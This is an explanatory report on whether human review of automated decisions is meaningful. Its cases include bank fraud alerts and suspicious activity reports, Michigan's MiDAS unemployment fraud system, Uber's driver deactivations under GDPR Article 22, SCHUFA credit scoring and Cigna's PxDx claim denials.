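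Suppose the Tugu transfers happened today and the bank's software flagged the third one. If an analyst read the alert, saw the pattern and released the payment without asking anyone, the bank would almost certainly be liable. Liability is less clear if the alert expired unread in a long queue. No employee would have known about the pattern, but the bank would have known if somebody had understood the information it held, and on Lord Sumption's wording that may be enough. If the software scored the transfer too low to raise an alert, Tugu could still argue that the account records alone were enough to reveal the pattern.

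A score alone may be weak evidence. In the earlier example, only 14% of the bank's 5,795 alerts were fraud. If a court treated every alert as grounds for an inquiry, the bank would have to make thousands of inquiries. HFW note that courts can consider the commercial context and the pressures of business. The more an alert explains about why a payment looks wrong, the harder it would be for a bank to justify ignoring it.

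An American appeal court considered unread warnings in *Studco v 1st Advantage*. A fraudster posing as a supplier emailed Studco, a building-products company, and told it to send payments to a new account at the credit union 1st Advantage, but the account belonged to somebody else. The credit union's software produced hundreds to thousands of warnings a day about names that did not match account numbers, but it did not notify anyone, and staff did not routinely read them.

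The trial court ordered the credit union to pay more than $558,000, according to Spotts Fain's *Fourth Circuit*. The appeal court reversed that judgment on 26 March 2025, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Holds UCC Article 4A Requires Beneficiary Bank's Actual Knowledge* (2025) reports. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that the American states have adopted, the receiving institution can rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name belongs to someone else. *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial court had in effect asked whether the credit union knew or should have known this, a standard that the appeal court rejected.

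The ruling gives receiving institutions a bad incentive to leave mismatch warnings unread, because paying people to read them may give the institution the knowledge that makes it liable. The title of Katten's *The More You Know Can Hurt You* refers to this problem. However, the decision covers only mismatched names and numbers at the receiving end, and Hong Kong's test gives banks less protection when they hold information but do not use it.

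Since November 2023, Hong Kong's regulator has had banks warn customers directly before they confirm a payment to a suspicious account. This may stop some people in Mrs Philipp's position, although she went ahead despite a police officer's warning. In a case like Tugu, the thief would be making the payment and would see the warning.

### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

Banks also have to watch for money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as legitimate, and report it to the state. The customer may be the suspect here, so phoning her for an explanation can be the wrong thing to do. In the UK, the report goes to the National Crime Agency (NCA) and is called a suspicious activity report. The process under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 usually works like this:

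| Step | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software, using settings the bank has chosen | Whether to flag the activity |
| First review | Analyst | Whether to close the alert or report it internally |
| Internal report | Nominated officer, a named person at the bank | Whether to send a report to the NCA |
| Request to go ahead with a payment | NCA | Whether to consent |

If the NCA does not refuse consent within seven working days, the bank can go ahead. If it refuses, the bank must wait up to another 31 days, and a court can extend that. The bank commits an offence if it tips the customer off in a way likely to harm an investigation.

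The Act places duties on the reviewers personally. An analyst commits a crime if she fails to report money laundering that she knows about or suspects, or that she had reasonable grounds to suspect, even if she did not. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. She has a defence if she neither knew nor suspected and her employer had not given her the required training. An analyst who closes alerts after two minutes each therefore puts herself at legal risk as well as her employer.

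American banks must normally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. In October 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, and the banking regulators issued guidance that relaxed what they expect of reviewers. A bank need not record why it decided against filing a report, or conduct a separate review, manual or otherwise, after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. This saves analysts time, but a bank that doesn't record why alerts were closed will find it harder to check later whether its analysts closed the right ones.

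Regulators still punish banks and payment firms that let alerts pile up. In April 2025 New York's financial regulator fined Block, the owner of the payment service Cash App, $40 million for failings that included a large backlog of unreviewed alerts.

### Bunq's software and its unanswered alerts

The online bank bunq and the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), went to court over whether a bank could use software instead of asking customers the traditional questions. DNB wanted bunq to find out more about how new customers intended to use their accounts, while bunq preferred to have AI monitor how customers used them. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* supports bunq's approach, arguing that a customer's transactions usually give a more accurate picture than what the customer tells the bank in advance.

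The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled on 18 October 2022 that DNB had not proved that bunq's method was illegal. Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* quotes the tribunal's reasoning that the law sets open standards and so leaves banks some choice of screening method. The tribunal also found that DNB had not proved that bunq's monitoring of private customers was inadequate. Silicon Canals reports that, in the tribunal's view, DNB had not made clear why bunq needed to ask existing business customers more questions.

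Bunq lost on some points. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) emphasises the breaches that the tribunal did find, including failures to investigate where customers' money came from and to identify the ultimate owners of business customers. The bank had also broken the rules on politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions that carry a risk of corruption). Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* concludes that bunq remained bound by the parts of DNB's original instruction that covered these breaches.

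Bunq won an earlier dispute about its software but later faced another over how it handled the software's alerts. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced a €2.6 million penalty for serious deficiencies between January 2021 and May 2022. Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025) reports that DNB examined four high-risk customer files and found that bunq had not sufficiently followed up the alerts in them. Bunq objected, arguing that it used advanced technology and had since strengthened its systems. Four files cannot show how often the bank neglected its alerts, but even accurate alerts are of no use if nobody follows them up.

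In other cases, reviewers never got an alert to follow up. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Metro Bank £16.7 million in 2024 after its system failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion. The regulator also fined Starling Bank almost £29 million because, from 2017, Starling's software had checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial Crime Compliance* describes both cases and cites a European Banking Authority finding that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of compliance technology.

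Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024), in *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, argue that AI systems need meaningful human control because a model with a fixed objective cannot adjust to events such as a war or a pandemic unless a person intervenes. The EU has since written a version of that requirement into law. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) is part of a new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation that will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. It lets them make decisions with automated systems, including AI, but requires meaningful human intervention in some of them. A person must be involved when the bank decides

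- whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer
- whether to carry out an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who is not a regular customer
- whether to tighten or relax its checks on a customer.

Closing an alert is not on that list, so if software dismisses a suspicious payment and the customer's account continues as before, Article 76 does not expressly require a person to review the decision. The human review it does require mainly protects customers from a wrongful refusal, and does much less to catch laundering that the software misses. The bank still has to report suspicious activity under other parts of the Regulation, so letting software close every alert unchecked would be unwise.

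### Customers whom banks block or drop by mistake

A bank that fears a fine for missing a money launderer has a reason to drop doubtful customers, most of whom may be innocent. Mason Hayes & Curran discuss two cases in which a warning was not enough to justify a refusal. In *Tonzip v 2Rivers*, a shipowner refused to unload a Russian company's cargo because screening software had linked the company to a person under sanctions. The English Commercial Court found the refusal speculative because there was no evidence that this person controlled the company in practice, and the shipowner had not properly considered documents suggesting otherwise.

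In the other case, a Slovenian bank, OTP banka, refused to open a basic account for a man because he was on an American sanctions list. This match was correct. An Advocate General, whose opinions advise the EU's Court of Justice but do not bind it, criticised the refusal in September 2025 because nothing indicated that opening the account would break local money-laundering law or that the bank could not run extra checks on him. In a case like this, a reviewer needs to decide whether the bank has a good reason to refuse the customer, and confirming that the software has found the right person does not settle that.

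British customers find it much harder to challenge a freeze that follows a suspicious activity report. English courts define suspicion as requiring only a possibility that is more than fanciful, and the reviewer's suspicion must be genuine but need not be reasonable. In *Shah v HSBC* (2012), a couple claimed more than US$300 million in losses after HSBC delayed their payments while it reported its suspicions. They lost because the court accepted that the bank's staff had genuinely suspected money laundering. Since 2015, the Proceeds of Crime Act has also protected banks from civil liability for reports made in good faith.

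A weak alert can therefore justify a freeze in one case but not a refusal in another. A reviewer who thinks there is a 14% chance that money is criminal can honestly say she suspects it, and her bank can then hold the payment while it waits for the NCA, even though the customer would be innocent about six times out of seven.

A customer who thinks a UK bank has treated her unfairly can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman can award compensation and tell the bank to remove a fraud marker, an entry on a shared database that can stop her opening accounts elsewhere for up to six years. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK banks must generally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account, though exceptions include suspected serious crime. In the US, an executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to look for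 banks that had dropped customers for their politics or religion, but it does little for customers whose payments merely resembled money laundering.

From July 2027, Article 76 will let EU customers obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it. That right does not cover suspicious activity reports, so if a bank freezes an account because of one, the customer may be unable to find out what the software flagged or whether anybody checked it.

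## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which ran without reviewers

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency often accused people of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), identified suspects, sent them a questionnaire, decided whether they had committed fraud and began collections. The agency later re-examined the findings and reversed most of them.

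The fullest account of how this worked comes from *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on claims by four people whom MiDAS had found guilty. Judge Alice Batchelder, who dissented in part, described each step, drawing on the trial court's opinions.

### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

A case usually began when a former employer objected to the claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between the person's benefits and wages. The wage records covered whole quarters, but people claim benefits by the week, so MiDAS divided each quarter's wages by 13 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every week. Batchelder gives the example of a woman who claims benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 a week since the start of January, which would make her January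 benefits look improper.

MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether she had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and why she believed she was entitled to them. The second question came with eight possible answers, and the outcome depended on which one she chose:

| Response | Outcome |
|---|---|
| She needed the money, or somebody else had filed or reported for her | Fraud |
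| She had not yet received her pay, gave net instead of gross pay, did not understand how to report, or thought her employer had reported for her | Overpayment by mistake, which she must repay |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

The claimant had no option to answer that she had qualified for the benefits. Answering "no" to the first question made no difference. She could add a written explanation, but MiDAS ignored it unless she had also chosen "other".

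Most of the fraud findings came after people failed to reply, according to a federal Department of Labor investigation. Many had good reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched six years of records, and Government Technology reports that some cases dated back to 2007. The system mailed letters to the last address on file, and the agency did not follow up on the thousands that came back undelivered. Other people got an email telling them to check an online account they might not have used for years.

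After a fraud finding, the claimant had to repay the benefits, pay a penalty of four times that amount, and pay interest of 1% a month on the total. Most states charged a penalty of 10% to 15%. If the woman in the example had received $400, and MiDAS caught up with her four years later, she would owe

$400 + $1,600 + $1,232 = $3,232

She had 30 days to contest the finding. After that it became final, and the state could intercept her tax refunds and take money from her wages. The letters gave a phone number for questions, but the state's Auditor General found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to it. Patti Cahoo, the first of the four plaintiffs, was preparing to file for bankruptcy when she learned from her credit report that she owed $34,475.

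People who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A second audit, covered in the station's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), found that the agency needed to gather more information before accusing people and to explain its accusations better. The agency had little financial reason to hurry, because its operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS.

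### Fixed rules and no one to question them

Agency staff and contractors programmed MiDAS with logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules such as "if there is no reply within ten days, find fraud". Unlike the retailer's fraud model, MiDAS used only these rules and no machine learning.

Michigan's system is still relevant to human review because removing the reviewer has the same effect however the software reaches its answer. Fraud also requires intent, which can't be established from a wage record or an unanswered letter. Even the Sixth Circuit majority, which ruled for the officials, thought it made no sense to let a program decide what a claimant had intended.

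A reviewer should find mistakes easier to spot in fixed rules than in a learned model, because a bad rule makes the same mistake every time it applies. An investigator who saw a few dozen cases of averaged wages could notice the pattern, but she could not correct the mistakes if she had to apply the same rule herself. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud findings and that the agency did not listen.

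Other employees dealt with the accused only after the finding. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes a collections manager, Debra Singleton, who had no power to stop collection. Her staff spoke to claimants by phone and told those who asked about the finding itself to hang up and call customer service. Another unit sent files to the state's lawyers when people who owed money went bankrupt, and had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid. None of this was meaningful human involvement. Courts have had to examine whether human review at Uber and the insurer Cigna was real, but Michigan's agency accepts that its computer decided many cases alone.

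In August 2015 staff told the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off. The next month a Department of Labor official wrote to her that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, but in November the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal law. In February 2017 the agency settled an earlier federal lawsuit. The agreement codified the new practice, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Only trained staff now decide whether a claimant committed fraud.

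### Re-examining 62,784 fraud findings

The agency re-examined a first batch of 22,427 fraud findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) and many others give 93% as the system's error rate, but it covers only that first batch.

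The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the full results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The agency separated the findings that the computer made alone from those that the computer started and then referred to an investigator. The numbers of reversals below are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Number reversed |
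|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% | about 44,100 |

The first batch seems to have consisted of computer-only findings. If so, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-only findings, a rate that is still very poor but well below 93%.

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. She might have to repay the $400, but not the $1,600 penalty. The figures exclude 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

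### Did the investigators make the difference?

The figures cover only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so they do not establish that investigators cut the error rate from 85% to 44%. They leave out the cases where review was most useful, in which an investigator looked at a flag and cleared the claimant.

The published figures are consistent with a correction rate (c in the earlier formula) of either about 86% or zero. If 85 of every 100 flags that reached investigators were false, the same share as in the computer-only cases, and the investigators confirmed all 15 true ones, they must also have confirmed about 12 false ones for 44% of their findings to be wrong (12 / 27 is about 44%). They would then have cleared 73 of the 85 innocent claimants, or about 86%. But if only 44 of every 100 flags that reached them were false, they could have confirmed every flag without reading it, and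 44% of their findings would still have been wrong.

The two groups of cases probably differed. Choosing "other" on the questionnaire took a case out of the automatic process, while a claimant who never replied stayed in it. Investigators would therefore have had the claimant's own answer more often, which may explain some of the improvement. The size of the groups is also uncertain. In May 2017 the agency put the number of cases with some staff involvement at about 28,000, over 5,000 more than in August.

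In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency reported that it had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over the quarter, a practice that the Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. The staff had evidently let the averaging stand, so most of the errors they missed came from a rule rather than from misjudging a particular claimant.

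Some of these claimants may still have been overpaid. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A reviewer with time to phone the claimant before the finding might have prevented those errors.

The comparison therefore supports human review somewhat, but much less than the gap of 41 percentage points suggests. Findings that are wrong 44% of the time are also a poor basis for a 400% penalty, whether a person or a computer made them.

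### The state pays damages

No one had reviewed the computer-only findings, so the accused had no reviewer to sue and had to sue the state, the managers or the companies that had worked on the system. Grant Bauserman sued the agency. He had collected benefits until March 2014, and that December the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. It did not look at the information he had sent until September, when it concluded that he had been eligible and returned the money.

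He and others claimed damages because the state had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to be heard. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state for violating its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The unemployment statute let people challenge a decision about their benefits, but it offered no adequate remedy for the seizure of property without a fair procedure.

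Under the ruling, the state can also be liable for its agents' actions, whether or not they are following official policy. Two of the three dissenting judges objected that only the legislature can create a right to damages. The third thought the majority should have kept an older test, under which the claim would have failed. The court decided that the claim could go ahead if the allegations were true, and the parties then settled for $20 million before trial.

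People accused by MiDAS qualified for the settlement only if the state had seized their wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The cut-off probably reflects the six-month limit for bringing such claims, which had already excluded one of the three original plaintiffs. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 could have suffered the same wrong and received nothing from the settlement.

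### The officials escape, and the contractors remain in court

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs sued in federal court in March 2017, naming nineteen agency staff and three contractors. The trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because each person's case depended on what notice they had received. In 2021 it dismissed the claims against Singleton and two other managers, who had not approved or knowingly accepted the unconstitutional policies or forms. It let the claims proceed against Moffett-Massey, who was named on the forms as having authorised them, and Geskey, whose group had reviewed them.

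In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that both had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Earlier cases clearly required a hearing before the state cut off current benefits. But these four plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them, and the state took their money months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. The majority found no earlier case holding that this process was inadequate, and it did not decide whether the forms were unconstitutional.

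Batchelder thought the harm was complete when MiDAS issued the finding, so the state should have given proper notice and a hearing before then. She would have let a jury decide whether the two supervisors were responsible. Her view fits the facts better, because a 30-day appeal period does little to protect someone who learns of the finding 18 months later from a seized tax refund. But the majority also disregarded the undelivered letters on the narrower ground that nobody had produced evidence linking the two supervisors to them.

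The majority added that it would have decided the case the same way if employees had carried out every step, because its test was about notice and the chance to be heard. Adding a human reviewer would therefore not have changed the result. The Department of Labor based its objection to automated fraud findings on federal rules for unemployment benefits. The appeals court did not settle whether automation itself violated the Constitution, because the trial court had not held the two supervisors responsible for the automation.

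Private companies are not normally liable for violating constitutional rights, but the trial court ruled in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) that two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, could be sued as if they were part of the state. FAST had configured the software and CSG had managed the project. Their employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager.

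FAST argued that the agency had treated silence as fraud before the company became involved. The court accepted this but refused to dismiss the claim because witnesses disagreed about whether FAST had helped write the questionnaires and notices. CSG argued that only the agency had decided what rules MiDAS would apply. The claims against both companies were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2023.

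## Uber and Cigna: courts examine whether human review was real

Unlike Michigan's unemployment agency, Uber and the American health insurer Cigna have argued that people made their decisions, so courts have had to ask what those people actually did.

### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

Uber's software checks for signs that a driver is cheating, such as unnecessary detours that inflate the fare. If Uber concludes that a driver committed fraud, it can deactivate the driver's account, which ends their work through the app. Four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, denied fraud and took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. They argued that software had dismissed them.

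Uber replied that the software only raised a signal. It said that employees on a specialist risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated the driver under internal protocols, and that two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated him. On paper, this is stricter than the usual review of a fraud alert, where a single analyst can decide.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021 because the drivers had not done enough to rebut it. Rebutting it was difficult because Uber held the records of what the team had done. The court also thought that a brief automatic block before any investigation did not affect a driver seriously enough for the legal limits on automated decisions to apply.

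In the deactivation case, the court believed that people had made the decisions, so Uber did not have to explain their logic to drivers. On the same day, the court ordered Ola, a rival of Uber, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). No Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

Another Amsterdam judgment from that spring is easy to confuse with this one. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an order to restore drivers' accounts within a week. Uber did not appear in that case, so the judges heard no evidence about its reviewers.

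The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the District Court in April 2023. It concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the Kraków employees had. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody had personal contact with the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had called the deactivations final.

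The two courts seem to have differed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The District Court accepted a plausible description of a review process, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the process had worked as described for these drivers. The appeal court's approach is fairer, because a dismissed driver cannot find out who read his file in Kraków or for how long. A driver may still be guilty if a court finds that the review was symbolic, because the finding means only that nobody had properly checked.

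The Court of Appeal also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

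### What Article 22 of the GDPR protects

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing one's livelihood qualifies, so the argument in Amsterdam was about the word "solely".

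A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 separately entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a human has really reviewed it. That is reasonable if the reviewer can correct mistakes. But if a court wrongly accepts a nominal review as real, the driver is worse off than he would be with no reviewer, because he loses the right to demand a human reviewer and an explanation without gaining an effective check. A company therefore has a legal reason to employ reviewers even if they never change a decision.

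In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers because of low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

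Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never deactivated anyone permanently without human review. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator's case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. It calculated the fine from Uber's turnover.

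The authority treated even temporary suspensions as significant, because a blocked driver cannot earn. In 2021, the District Court had treated a short block as less serious. If the fine survives the appeal, a bank that freezes an account automatically and has an analyst check it the next day could not assume that the freeze is too short to fall under Article 22, since even an overnight freeze can harm a customer whose rent is due.

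### When producing the score is the decision

In the Uber case, one company ran the software and employed the reviewers. Lenders often buy their scores from another company, which makes it harder to identify who made the decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit-reference agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it had not made any decision, because lenders were free to use the score as they liked.

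The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the lender could not explain it because it had never seen how the score was calculated.

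Fraud scores can work in the same way. If a bank buys its scores from a vendor and its analysts close nearly every account that scores above 90, the vendor may already have made the decision when it calculated the score, even if an analyst signs off on each closure. Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the calculation of a driver's "fraud probability score" as an automated decision in its companion ruling on Ola.

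The phrase "draws strongly" is hard to apply. A lender probably draws strongly on a score if it refuses 98% of low scorers, but probably not if it reads their files and refuses half. The Court did not say what refusal rate between those figures would be enough, or how to treat a reviewer who studies every file and still agrees with the score.

### The right to an explanation

An explanation is of little use if the recipient cannot understand it. In the Austrian case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know why, and the Court of Justice ruled on her rights in February 2025.

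The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, a company might tell a customer that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

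A fraudster could use the same explanation to get past the check next time. In conflicts over trade secrets, the Court held that national law cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure. The company must instead give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the customer may see. This procedure could also help with fraud models, but it is slow for someone who needs her account today.

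Few people are likely to go that far. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites a survey in which nearly two in five people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them.

### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate things such as a person's reliability. Ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

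The Act's definition leaves "meaningful" undefined, so it mostly puts into statute the question the Amsterdam judges had already asked. The Act makes a bigger change to the consequences of the answer. A British company can now generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided it tells the person about the decision, lets her respond and contest it, and gives her access to human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use health data, so hospitals gain much less freedom than banks.

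For a bank customer, this can mean that a person reviews her case only after software has closed her account, and only if she complains. This is more honest than a symbolic review, because the bank need not pretend that an analyst made the decision. But it protects only customers who complain, and someone who has just lost access to her money may have more urgent problems to deal with.

The EU may also loosen its rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

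### Cigna's list of matching codes

Cigna's case concerns payment for care that patients had already received, so its software did not diagnose anyone or suggest treatment. Its process, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or procedure on a doctor's bill with the code for the patient's condition. If the condition is on Cigna's list for that procedure, Cigna pays the bill automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can approve a denial on the ground that the care was not medically necessary.

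The non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 claims took ten seconds.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken the doctors a combined 100 hours. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. If she had spent six minutes on each claim, as a bank's fraud analyst might on an alert, she would have needed 12,100 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

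The reviews were fast because ordinary ones were expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial handled by a nurse and then a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the PxDx list cost about as much, so it had been cheaper to pay the bills than to review them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change made financial sense only if the doctor's part cost almost nothing.

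Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients whose claims Dopke denied. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because his bones hurt, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Two Cigna doctors had approved the mistaken denial by then, so a second reviewer does not always correct the first one's error.

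Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If that estimate held for the 300,000 denials, patients did not appeal about 285,000 of them.

### What Cigna says in reply

Cigna says the process is meant to pay doctors faster and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. A doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial because doctors in its network should not bill them for it.

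If Cigna's 94% and ProPublica's 300,000 are both right, about five million claims went through the process in those two months, and the software paid 4.7 million of them without involving a doctor. That is good for patients, but it does not help settle whether the 300,000 denials were correct.

In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers also call the reported 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. They quote ProPublica's sentence that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny". But in the article, that sentence is part of a passage describing the views of Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who created the system. Muney also told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

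The dispute over seconds is partly about what the doctor was supposed to decide. If she only had to confirm that two codes did not match, a second or two might be enough, although the software could do that without her. If she had to decide whether the patient needed the test, she would need the patient's history, and even 30 seconds with only the codes would be too short. Van Terheyden's claim failed the code check, but the test was medically necessary.

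### A medical director who pushes the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) is the main ruling so far. Judge Dale Drozd generally had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

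The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software and approved the denials. Drozd held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plans as letting an algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He reached that conclusion even assuming that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, the standard most favourable to an insurer.

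He applied the same reasoning to a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they could not even oversee the algorithm. The patients can enforce this law through the state's ban on unfair business practices.

Cigna argued that ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, overrode the California claim. ERISA makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd thought the California law qualified because it changes what insurers and customers may agree to. A Californian cannot, for example, accept a lower premium in exchange for letting software, rather than a professional, decide what is medically necessary.

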